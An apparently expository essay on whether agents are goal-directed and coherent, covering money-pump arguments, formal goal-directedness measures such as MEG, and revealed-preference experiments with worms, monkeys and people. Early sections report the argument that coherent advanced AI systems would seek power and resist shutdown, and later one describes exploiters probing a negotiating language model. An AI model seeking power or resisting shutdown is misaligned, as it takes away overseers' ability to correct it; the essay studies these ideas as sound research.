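A firm's charter, owners and accounts usually make profit an outcome that counts, but they don't fully settle which other outcomes count. Suppose a company sells some shares on 31 March and buys the same shares back in April, paying a fee each time. The trades make sense if the sale reduces the company's tax bill for the year that ended in March, but they look like a money pump if we list only what the company owns.

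For a language model, the candidates include the user's request, the developer's training objective and the options in an experimenter's question. Suppose a model picks whichever of two charities comes first in the question. When the experimenter reverses the order, the model's choices conflict if the outcomes are donations to charities, but they are consistent if the outcome is "naming the first option". The second description seems perverse only because we assume the model is choosing between charities.

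Nicholas Shea (2026) argues in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* that organisms and AI agents both have purposes, but that an organism has its own, while at present people impose an AI agent's. If he is right, a biologist can be wrong about which outcomes matter to a worm, whereas a developer who lists the outcomes that matter to a model is partly deciding what its purpose is. Shea doesn't think that only living things could ever have purposes of their own, and he sees tiny hints of AI systems moving towards having them.

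Observing more behaviour won't always reveal what an agent wants. Mindermann and Armstrong proved in 2018 that behaviour alone doesn't determine both an agent's goal and how well it pursues that goal. For example, someone who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and playing terribly, or trying to lose and playing superbly. Both explanations predict the same moves, so an observer has to assume something about either the player's goal or their competence to infer the other. Some formal measures of goal-directedness deal with this problem by restricting the possible goals in advance.

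### Whether the threat of exploitation makes agents coherent

Thornley reconstructs the money-pump argument about advanced AI in three steps. First, theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Second, sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that we will be able to represent these systems as maximising expected utility. Writers who use this argument often add that such systems will look goal-directed, seek power and resist shutdown.

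In Yudkowsky's own, more modest version, which Ngo quotes, strong enough optimisation should remove any inconsistency that humans could easily work out, so we shouldn't expect to predict one in advance. That leaves room for subtler inconsistencies, including ones that would take too many resources to fix.

One reply to Shah's objection doesn't depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or any other. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and gets a score for the results. A system that spent resources only to end up where it started would score badly, so training would remove that tendency. This reply is persuasive when the training does score results, but it is a claim about how developers build particular systems.

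*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) makes a more general case for this kind of pressure. Grace uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Inconsistent preferences waste resources, which could lead to change in three ways. An agent may notice the waste and reform itself. Its makers or natural selection may replace it with something less wasteful. Or it may lose out to more consistent competitors.

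Pressure towards coherence can exist without being strong enough to make an agent coherent. It also doesn't determine which goal the agent ends up with. The money pump gives the circular trader a reason to drop one of its three preferences but no reason to choose a particular one, since dropping any of them would make it consistent. The trader would rank A first if it dropped the preference for C over A, B first if it dropped the one for A over B, and C first if it dropped the one for B over C.

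The more recent argument depends less on theorems. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) still think superintelligent AI will very likely behave in a goal-oriented way, mainly because companies want such behaviour for its usefulness and because solving problems over a long period already amounts to pursuing a goal. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) disputes the related idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as power and resources, arguing that sweeping predictions made before there is any evidence very rarely come true. That is a reason to look at how AI systems behave, but a poor track record for such predictions in general doesn't identify a mistake in this one.

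### A theorem with a missing condition

Thornley disputes the first step, the claim that the theorems exist. He checked the ones people cite and found that none has the required conclusion. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links four axioms to a utility function but does not address exploitation. Neither does a similar theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, who derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences instead of taking them as given.

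*Dutch book* arguments show that an agent with inconsistent degrees of belief can be exploited. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and also 60% confident that it won't. They should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Whatever the weather, they pay £1.20 and get back £1. But this shows only that an agent's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, which puts no limit on its preferences. The *complete class theorem* is more relevant to preferences because it connects avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

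Part of this dispute is about what "coherence theorem" means. Arbital also uses the term for results that translate one kind of consistency into a mathematical structure, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does that. The more substantial disagreement is about completeness. Gustafsson offers money pumps for all four axioms, but his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent can safely have incomplete preferences, it avoids those pumps too.

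Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always picks something when it has to choose. An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. Adding a small bonus to one option can show which. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album probably still has none if the egg comes with a dollar.

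In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with such gaps. In an example adapted from Thornley, A is the egg with $100, A-minus is the egg alone, and B is the album. A collector prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. If she holds A and a dealer offers her B in exchange, she may accept, since she doesn't prefer A to B. The dealer then offers her A-minus for B, and she may accept that too, in which case she has given up $100 for nothing.

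Thornley points out that her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. She can protect herself by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She turned down A when she took B, so she now refuses A-minus and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred A-minus to B.

The rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. Thornley also shows that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent moves on to a later choice only if at least one option there is no worse than anything it is passing up, so the rule always leaves it an acceptable option. An agent that doesn't know which offers are coming may still lose money, but Thornley attributes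 that to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

The rule makes behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose two collectors with the same preferences both own the album, and a dealer offers each of them the egg alone in exchange. One gave up the egg and $100 to get the album, so she refuses. The other inherited the album and may accept. If so, an observer who looks only at the present offer can't tell why they chose differently.

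In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales also concludes that the argument from exploitation to expected utility fails, although he thinks the way it fails helps show how to model advanced AI. Both he and Thornley can accept that some future AI systems will maximise expected utility, but they deny that avoiding exploitation is enough to show it.

### A committee with vetoes

When Thornley posted *There are no coherence theorems* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter challenged him to describe a capable and useful system with incomplete preferences. The AI researcher John Wentworth had already suggested in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that such a system could be a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto.

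Suppose the collector is really a committee of two. One member cares about money and the other about family, and they give the three options these utilities:

| Option | Money member | Family member |
|---|---|---|
| A (egg and $100) | 3 | 2 |
| A-minus (egg alone) | 2 | 1 |
| B (album) | 1 | 3 |

The committee makes a swap only if neither member loses and at least one gains. Both members prefer A to A-minus, so the committee does too. They disagree about the album (B), so the committee has no preference between it and either version of the egg (A or A-minus). The committee therefore keeps whichever of A or B it starts with.

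No dealer can money-pump this committee, because each swap it accepts raises at least one member's utility and lowers neither's, so no series of swaps can take it from A to A-minus. Unlike the collector with her rule, the committee doesn't have to remember what it has turned down. But its decisions must be unanimous, because majority voting can give a committee circular preferences even when none of its members has them.

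If an agent ranks a finite list of options transitively and without ties, but leaves some pairs unranked, then some group of complete rankings agrees on exactly the comparisons the agent makes. So an observer can always describe the agent as a committee that prefers one option to another only when every member does. This may be literally true of a firm whose founders each hold a veto, but for a single person or a neural network it may only be a way of writing down the preferences. An observer can't tell from the ranking alone whether the agent really has separate members.

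In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that the members have a reason to give up their vetoes. Suppose the committee will get one of two offers, with equal probability. One would raise the money member's utility by 10 and lower the family member's by 1, and the other would do the reverse. With vetoes, the committee refuses whichever offer comes. If the members agree beforehand to accept either, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. A committee that kept making such agreements would act more and more as if it had one utility function. But the agreements have to be binding, because whichever member loses from an offer will want to veto it. Founders can sign a contract that a court will enforce, but no court can enforce an agreement between one person's conflicting wishes.

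### Who meets an exploiter

AI Impacts notes that the pressure towards coherence applies only to entities with preferences that their own choices could frustrate. A rock has no such preferences, so it faces no pressure towards coherence, even though it maximises a utility function in Shah's sense.

A worm can waste energy by crawling in circles between patches of food, even though no one is trading with it. *Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of replicators with random reflexes, some of which keep changing one thing into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. If these loops use energy, replicators without them will tend to leave more descendants. Selection can therefore remove circular behaviour without any exploiter, but only in situations that an animal's ancestors met often. An inconsistency that appears only in a laboratory dish has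 never reduced the species' reproductive success.

People do meet exploiters, such as gyms that profit when customers buy a year's membership in January and stop coming in February. But customers can learn from the experience, and many countries have laws that let people cancel some kinds of contract soon after signing.

Firms in financial markets face the most direct version. Suppose a bank offers €1.20 for £1, $1.10 for €1, and £0.80 for $1. A trader who starts with £1 million can turn it into €1.2 million, then $1.32 million, then £1,056,000, a profit of £56,000. Other traders' computers look for this kind of mistake, so a bank that didn't correct its rates quickly would lose a lot of money. It would have no such reason to correct inconsistent choices of paintings for its lobby.

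A language model that buys or negotiates for someone may face equally determined exploiters. A dishonest seller with access to the same model can test thousands of approaches from an identical starting point, then use the one that works best. The user loses the money, so the pressure on the model is indirect and comes through developers who want to keep their customers. Thornley's rule would help only if the model had a record of what it had turned down. A model that starts every conversation afresh could trade A for B in one conversation and B for A-minus in the next.

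## Formal measures of goal-directedness and what they need from a system

Utility theorems give the conditions under which preferences are consistent, but they don't measure how well a particular goal explains what a worm or a firm does. Several researchers have tried to define such a measure. Most start from the *intentional stance*, a way of predicting behaviour that the philosopher Daniel Dennett described in *True Believers* (1981).

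An observer who takes the intentional stance treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. A chess player who knows nothing about her computer opponent's circuits can still predict that it won't take her knight if it would then lose a rook. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which assumes that a thing will do what its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set.

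For Dennett, the only test of whether something has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense is whether the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. What it is made of doesn't matter. He writes that the stance works on people, most other mammals and even clams, which stay shut until they "believe" the danger has passed. By the same test, a company wants profit if we can predict its prices by assuming that it does.

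Dennett excludes trivial cases, such as a lectern that stays put because it "wants" to be where it is. The intentional stance doesn't help us predict the lectern's behaviour, because we already knew it would do nothing and chose its desires to fit.

### Patterns and observers

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different objection. If Martians could predict everything people do by tracking subatomic particles, they would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us. We would then apparently be agents to one another but not to them.

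Dennett replies that an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. People can order 500 shares in General Motors by telephone with countless different finger movements and words, all of which have about the same effect on the market. A Martian who tracked only particles would predict one such order correctly but miss what all the possible orders have in common.

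Dennett made the reply more precise in *Real Patterns* (1991). His example is a picture made of 900 dots, in which ten black dots and ten white dots alternate along each row, with a few errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but stating the rule and listing the errors takes fewer. By his definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has found that description. Goals are real in the same way if they summarise behaviour that would otherwise take much longer to describe.

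But the same data can contain two real patterns. Suppose Brown and Jones each attribute a different set of beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both sets usually predict her behaviour. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and each dismisses his own failures as noise. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which set is really Ella's, in which case the observer can choose either. His reply therefore shows that goals needn't be invented by the observer, but it leaves open whether each entity has only one correct set of them. If it doesn't, Ella might seem more coherent in Brown's description than in Jones's.

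### A score for a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming the system has a goal than by guessing at random.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. It goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

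1. Choose the decision and the target. Here the decision is whether to go left or right, and the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Propose a utility function over the target, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each possible level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. (A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation.)
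4. Find which of these policies best predicts the mouse, and compare its predictions with chance.

The third step allows for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly. It uses the most random policy that reaches a given level of success, to avoid assuming anything beyond the goal and that level. For example, a mouse could reach 80% by finding cheese every time it is on the left and 60% of the time it is on the right. Wanting cheese doesn't explain that difference, so the model for 80% success is a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time on either side.

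For a single decision, the score is

MEG = average of log(probability that the best policy gives to the actual choice) − log(1 ÷ number of options).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The best model of this mouse assigns a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese and 0.2 to moving away, so the first term is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

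A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because assuming that it wants to avoid the cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score. The score is always 0 for a goal that the system's decisions can't affect, such as one about yesterday's weather.

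If the observer doesn't know the goal, MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. For longer tasks, a computer can search for the highest-scoring function. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to two and scored an agent that behaved optimally in each case. Its score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 nats to 21.4, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent succeeded deliberately. When the computer searched for a goal instead, the score fell only from about 34 to 32. The agent was still heading for the nearest goal square, so a narrower goal than the stated one predicted its path well.

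### Comparing scores from different tasks

An agent can therefore pursue its goal perfectly in two tasks and get very different scores, which makes it hard to compare systems as different as a worm and a company. If the mouse with 80% success makes ten independent choices instead of one, its score is 10 × 0.19, or about 1.9 nats. That is nearly three times the score of a mouse that makes one choice perfectly.

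The largest possible score is the sum of log(number of options) over all the decisions, so an obvious fix is to divide the score by this sum. In the last row of this table, the mouse chooses among four directions and picks each of the three wrong ones equally often.

| Behaviour | MEG (nats) | Largest possible | MEG ÷ largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice of two, right 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
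| One choice of two, always right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Ten choices of two, each right 80% of the time | 1.93 | 6.93 | 0.28 |
| One choice of four, right 80% of the time | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.48 |

Dividing solves the problem of comparing ten choices with one. The mouse with four directions to choose from still scores higher than the mouse with two. This seems fair, since an 80% success rate is harder to reach when random choice would succeed 25% of the time than when it would succeed 50% of the time.

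However, the observer decides how many options there are. Suppose she also records which front paw the mouse moves first, and the paw is random and has nothing to do with the cheese. There are now four options, left or right with either paw. The mouse behaves as before and its MEG is still 0.19, but the largest possible score has doubled to 1.39, so the divided score falls from 0.28 to 0.14.

She could instead divide by the score of a mouse that always gets the cheese. That score is still 0.69 when she records the paws, so the result goes back to 0.28. But any division hides how strong the evidence is. A mouse that is always right scores 1 whether it has made one choice or ten, although a mouse moving at random would get one choice right half the time and ten in a row only once in 1,024 attempts.

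The divided score also mixes ability with effort. Everitt and colleagues' score avoids this, but they first have to measure a model's abilities separately. It is hard to imagine an equivalent test for a whole firm.

### What an observer has to supply

The choice of target can make the score too low or too high. If the mouse is looking for warmth and the observer records only cheese, the mouse may seem to have no goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that responds predictably is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, as long as the observer allows enough possible utility functions. The broken program that always prints "7" would get a perfect score for the goal of printing "7". For the same reason, they say, scoring a language model on the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. The target has to be something the text brings about, such as a working program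 or a sale.

The observer also has to decide what the system is responding to. Suppose the mouse finds cheese by smell, the smell points to the correct side 80% of the time, and the mouse always follows it. The mouse scores 0.19 if the model includes only the position of the cheese, but 0.69 if the model also includes the smell, because the mouse always makes the best choice given what it smells. An observer who knows less about an animal's senses may therefore conclude that the animal is less goal-directed.

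To calculate MEG, an observer must be able to run other policies in the same environment as well as watch the system, because she has to know what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Running them is easy in a computer simulation, but the calculation may take too long when there are many variables.

A score may also change in new conditions. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that goes to the cheese and a mouse that always goes right both score 0.69. If the cheese is on the left half the time, the first mouse still scores 0.69, but the second scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system under deliberate changes, or studying its internal workings, might separate true goals from ones that only fit the original conditions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* takes the second approach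 and looks inside models for information relevant to a goal. It argues that behaviour alone can identify a goal only under strong assumptions, such as perfect generalisation to new environments, which language model agents are unlikely to meet.

The table below shows what an observer might use to score the four kinds of entity.

| Entity | Decisions | Targets | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
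| Worm | Which patch of food to enter and when to leave | Amount of each kind of bacteria eaten | A dish with food that the experimenter arranges |
| Person | In an experiment, which option to take; over a life, no agreed list | In an experiment, money or goods; over a life, no agreed list | A laboratory task; cannot be filled for a life |
| AI agent | Each command it sends to a computer | Files, test results or account balances afterwards | A copy of the computer, restarted for each run; cannot be filled for the open internet |
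| Firm | Prices, hiring and investment, if these belong to the firm and not to its departments | Profit, sales or market share | Cannot be filled, except with a simulated market |

The worm's row is the most complete, though only for a worm choosing food in a dish. The AI agent's row is nearly as complete if the experimenter assigns the task, but a model with a goal nobody has listed could get a misleadingly low score. For the firm, the observer would need to know what its profits would have been at other prices, given how its competitors would have reacted. An economist could estimate this with a model of the market, but the firm's score would then depend on that model.

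### Agents, devices and adaptation

An earlier definition compares a goal with a mechanical rule instead of with chance. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) observe a triangle moving around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. The triangle could be an agent trying to reach one of the balloons, or a device that reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, for example by turning when it meets a wall. The observer gives each explanation a prior probability of one half, then uses Bayes' rule to update on the triangle's path.

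The method gives odds of about 940 to 1 that a triangle going straight to a balloon is an agent, and more than 100 million to 1 that one running in circles for 25 steps is a device. This helps answer the complaint that the raters in Sohl-Dickstein's survey had confused coherence with simplicity, because the method doesn't attribute a goal to a system when a simple reaction explains its behaviour better. But it has no category for systems that are neither agents nor devices. It gave a triangle that moved at random a 92% probability of being a device, although neither explanation fitted it well.

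In another test, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns round and goes to a different one. If the observer assumes that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, a device is the better explanation, but if she allows for occasional changes of goal, the triangle is overwhelmingly likely to be an agent. The same assumption could determine whether someone who gives up a new year's resolution counts as goal-directed.

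Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, criticise this approach for considering only what a system actually does. A rock of the right size may block a pipe perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. To test a mouse, an experimenter could move the cheese, let the mouse learn about the change, and see whether it changes its route. A firm passes if it would change its prices on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

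By this definition, an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent. If someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning system as an agent when its training is included, but generally not the finished policy alone, because it no longer changes. Language models complicate this because, even after training, they can change their plans when a user tells them that a command now does something different.

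The method also miscounts agents when a person and a robot share exactly the same utility function, because it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Two business partners who both want only the firm's profit would presumably also be counted as one. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer, which can change when an observer draws the same causal model differently.

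Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead ask how a policy is likely to have arisen. They generate some policies at random and others by choosing a random reward and finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The score is

(probability of getting this policy from a random reward) ÷ (probability of getting it at random).

They can also compare *sparse* rewards, which only a few situations provide, with ordinary ones. Calculating these probabilities exactly takes too long, so they train a classifier to estimate them. If the classifier estimates an 80% chance that a policy came from a reward, the score is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

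In small artificial worlds, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever chose to stay where it was. Xu and Rivera also trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, some on feedback about one word-piece in each text and others on feedback about every word-piece. A classifier could tell the two kinds of copy apart from their internal activity, even on a different set of mathematics problems. This is evidence that the type of training leaves a recognisable trace, but doesn't show that either copy has a goal. There is also no obvious way to generate the random worms or random firms that the ratio would need.

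### Measures from 2026

More recent work hasn't settled on a definition. *Math for AI safety (2026)*, an introduction for mathematicians, lists precise definitions of goals and beliefs among the things still to be found. In the meantime, it suggests measuring an AI system's *time horizon*, the difficulty of the hardest tasks that it completes about half the time. This measures capability and doesn't require a definition of a goal.

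Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a measure that applies to an unusually wide range of systems. It is the fraction of the total information in a system's observations, actions and outcomes that is common to all three. They prove that this fraction can't exceed 0.5 outside quantum physics and that it is lower when a system chooses its actions. They test these limits on a double pendulum, reinforcement learning agents and conversations with language models. The measure can cover all of these because it doesn't refer to a goal, but for the same reason it can't show whether a system pursues one goal or several conflicting ones.

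*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency (2026)* argues that behaviour is a poor guide to agency because circumstances can stop a system from acting. A brain, for example, keeps its capacity for agency even when the body can't carry out its intentions. As the title indicates, the proposed test is only a necessary condition, so a system could pass it without being an agent.

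The Functional Intentionality Test, by Chiappetta and Mahari, takes its idea of intention from philosophy and American court cases. According to *Defining AI Agents (2026)*, the test rates a system's purpose at level 0 if the system only reacts, level 1 if it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and level 2 if it keeps a goal within a single context. These levels could help a regulator compare chatbots, but level 1 requires restating a goal, which a worm can't do even if it pursues one steadily.

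### Agency relative to a frame

Perhaps no definition could avoid such choices. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that something can be called an agent only relative to a *reference frame*. The frame specifies where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They say their argument is philosophical and not yet formally proved.

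Where an observer draws the boundary of an agent can by itself change how coherent the agent seems. Given the same prompt, a language model produces almost the same probabilities each time, and a random number generator then helps to pick the words. The agent is therefore inconsistent from run to run if the generator counts as part of it, but nearly consistent if the generator counts as part of its surroundings. The same problem arises with firms, because an observer could include or exclude a subsidiary, a contractor or the founder's family.

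Abel and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They suggest that we might prefer frames that give better predictions or explanations, and a frame that grouped the left half of a worm with the dish would do badly by that standard. The example of Ella shows that more than one frame may still predict well.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder (2025)* goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds problems with MacDermott and colleagues' definition and argues that researchers who look for goals inside a model also struggle to say what would count as one. Yet two people who agree on the mouse's options, target and surroundings will both calculate 0.19.

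A goal-directedness score depends on the task, commands and targets, much as speed depends on a frame of reference. Physicists can compare speeds because they know how to convert from one frame to another, but nobody has an equivalent rule for converting a worm's score for choosing food into a firm's score for setting prices. Two AI agents' scores can be compared without such a rule if the agents work on the same task with the same commands and targets.

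## Choice experiments with animals and people

Unlike most scores for goal-directedness, tests of choice consistency don't require an observer to propose a goal. Economists have given much the same test to schoolchildren, Dutch adults, capuchin monkeys and roundworms, and more recently to language models.

### How shopping can reveal a contradiction

A shopper has $8 to spend on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, and buys 2 apples and 3 oranges. The next day the shop swaps the prices, and the shopper, who again has $8, buys 3 apples and 2 oranges. Neither purchase looks odd, but each basket would have been cheaper on the other day:

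| Basket | Cost on day 1 (apples $1, oranges $2) | Cost on day 2 (apples $2, oranges $1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 3 oranges | $8 (bought) | $7 |
| 3 apples, 2 oranges | $7 | $8 (bought) |

On day 1 the shopper could have had 4 apples and 2 oranges for $8, but took 2 apples and 3 oranges instead. If more fruit is better, 3 apples and 2 oranges is worse than the basket the shopper turned down, so the shopper must like 2 apples and 3 oranges more than 3 apples and 2 oranges. On day 2 the shopper could have had 2 apples and 4 oranges, but took 3 apples and 2 oranges. By the same reasoning, the shopper must like 3 apples and 2 oranges more than 2 apples and 3 oranges. No utility function can fit both choices, because it would have to give each basket a higher number than the other.

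The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions of this kind. Suppose a chooser takes basket xᵢ at prices pᵢ, and write pᵢ·xⱼ for what basket xⱼ would have cost at those prices. The choice reveals that xᵢ is at least as good as xⱼ if

pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xⱼ.

Under GARP, if a chain of such choices leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, the chooser must not take xⱼ when xᵢ is strictly cheaper. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if it could have been produced by a utility function for which more is better. With only two goods, it is enough to check pairs of choices, because any contradiction across a longer chain includes a contradiction between two choices.

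A chooser either satisfies GARP or doesn't, so economists also measure how serious any violations are. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the largest fraction e of the budget at which every contradiction disappears, if only baskets costing up to that fraction count as affordable. The shopper had $8 each time and turned down a $7 basket. At e = 7/8, the reduced budget is $7, so that basket would have left nothing for extra fruit, and indifference could explain both choices. The shopper's CCEI is therefore 0.875.

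The index depends on the worst contradiction, not on how many there are. Someone who makes this mistake once in a month of shopping gets 0.875, and so does someone who makes it every other day.

### Why a random chooser can pass

A shopper who chooses at random will often satisfy GARP. Suppose the fruit can be cut into pieces, and the shopper is equally likely to pick any way of spending the $8. The two days' choices contradict each other only if the shopper takes fewer than 2⅔ apples on day 1 and fewer than 2⅔ oranges on day 2. Each has a probability of one third, so both happen one time in nine, and the shopper satisfies GARP the other eight times.

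The *power* of a test is its ability to detect a shopper who chooses at random, and it depends on how the budgets overlap. If the shopper had $8 one day and $16 the next at the same prices, and spent all the money each day, their choices could not violate GARP. Power is also low when two budgets barely cross. If only a twentieth of the possible baskets on one day were affordable on the other, a random shopper would violate GARP at most one time in twenty. Adding more budgets that cross near the middle creates more opportunities for a violation.

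### Worms that pay with their throats

Katzen and colleagues built a version of this shop for *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. The two goods were the bacteria *Comamonas*, on which worms grow quickly, and *Bacillus simplex*, on which they grow a little more slowly. A vacuum clamp held each worm by the middle of its body where two streams of liquid met, each carrying one of the foods, but the worm could still wave its head from one stream to the other.

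A worm swallows by contracting its throat, and electrodes recorded every contraction for 12 minutes. The researchers treated these contractions as money and set prices by diluting the food, since a worm needs twice as many contractions to swallow the same number of bacteria when the food is half as dense. Each contraction in one stream meant one fewer in the other, so the worm had to trade off the two foods. Worms differed a lot in how often they swallowed, so the researchers compared the share of contractions that went to each food instead of giving each worm a fixed budget.

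The experiment used 203 worms and seven combinations of food densities. Of the worms, 104 had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods, and 99 had not. Between 6 and 28 worms from each group faced each combination. As the density of the better food rose relative to that of the worse food, the worms used a larger share of their contractions on the better food. When the better food was very dilute, they used most of their contractions on the worse food. Katzen and colleagues averaged each group's choices and found no violations of GARP.

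However, they calculated that a random chooser would pass a test with these seven budgets 87% of the time. Two of the budgets allowed very little of the better food, which left few opportunities for a contradiction. They therefore turned to a set of eleven budgets that economists had used on people, which a random chooser passes only 6% of the time. They didn't test any worms on these eleven budgets, but used the results from the first seven to predict what worms would choose. They estimated that the predicted averages would pass at least 98% of the time.

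### The average worm

Each worm faced only one budget, because a worm that had filled up on the first might have chosen differently on the second. The experiment therefore shows consistency in group averages, but could not test whether any single worm chose consistently.

The difference matters because averages can be inconsistent when every individual is consistent. Suppose two people visit the fruit shop on both days:

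| | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 apples, 4 oranges | 2 apples, 4 oranges |
| Second person | 4 apples, 2 oranges | 4 apples, 0 oranges |
| Average | 2 apples, 3 oranges | 3 apples, 2 oranges |

Both people satisfy GARP, since neither chose one basket over another they could afford on the first day and then reversed that choice on the second. But averaging their baskets for each day gives the same two inconsistent choices as before.

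Averaging can also hide an inconsistency. Suppose the original, inconsistent shopper is joined by someone who buys 6 apples and 1 orange on day 1, and 1 apple and 6 oranges on day 2. Their average basket is 4 apples and 2 oranges on day 1, and 2 apples and 4 oranges on day 2. Each average basket would have cost $10 on the other day, so the averages show no contradiction.

Averaging also weakens the test. The 6% figure comes from drawing one random share for each budget. If fifteen worms per budget each divided their contractions at random, their average share would be close to a half every time, and a chooser who always spends half its budget on each good never violates GARP. So even the eleven budgets might not reveal that a group of worms was choosing at random. The worms' strong response to price is better evidence that they choose systematically.

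Katzen and colleagues prove that, with two goods, a chooser satisfies GARP if it never spends a smaller share of its budget on a good when that good becomes relatively cheaper. The fruit shopper broke this rule by spending $2 on apples when they cost $1 and $6 when they cost $2. A worm could follow it without comparing any baskets, by bending its head further towards whichever side smells better. Choices can also satisfy GARP without following the rule. Someone who always buys equal numbers of apples and oranges spends a smaller share on apples when they become relatively cheaper, but never contradicts themselves.

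A reviewer of the paper by Katzen and colleagues suspected that the worms were following a single attractive smell that was stronger in one stream, rather than trading off two goods. In that case, two dilutions of the same bacterium would have given similar results. The published version reports in reply that worms swallowed equally fast in either food if they had grown up with it, and more slowly if they hadn't. That is hard to explain if the foods differ only in the strength of one smell. It shows that worms can tell the foods apart, but not that they weigh them against each other as two different goods.

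The average worm has choice consistency, but nobody has identified the goal that its choices serve. A worm trying to eat as many bacteria as possible would have fed only from the denser stream, and one that wanted only the better food would have ignored the other. The worms usually ate some of each. They may benefit from a mixture, be checking whether something better has appeared on the other side, or be unable to keep their heads still.

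### Capuchins and repeated choices

Monkeys have to learn a budget by trial and error, so they usually make many choices at the same prices. Experimenters can explain a budget to people, who in most GARP experiments make one choice from each budget. Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2021), in *Making sense of monkey business*, point out that researchers have mostly tested animals' average choices but people's individual choices, which are tests of different kinds of rationality.

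Whether the random fruit shopper passes depends on the test. Suppose they visit the shop fifteen times at each set of prices. At least two of the thirty baskets will almost certainly contradict each other, so a strict test will fail the shopper more than 99% of the time. But their average basket will be close to 4 apples and 2 oranges at the first prices and 2 apples and 4 oranges at the second, so a test of averages will pass them more than 99% of the time.

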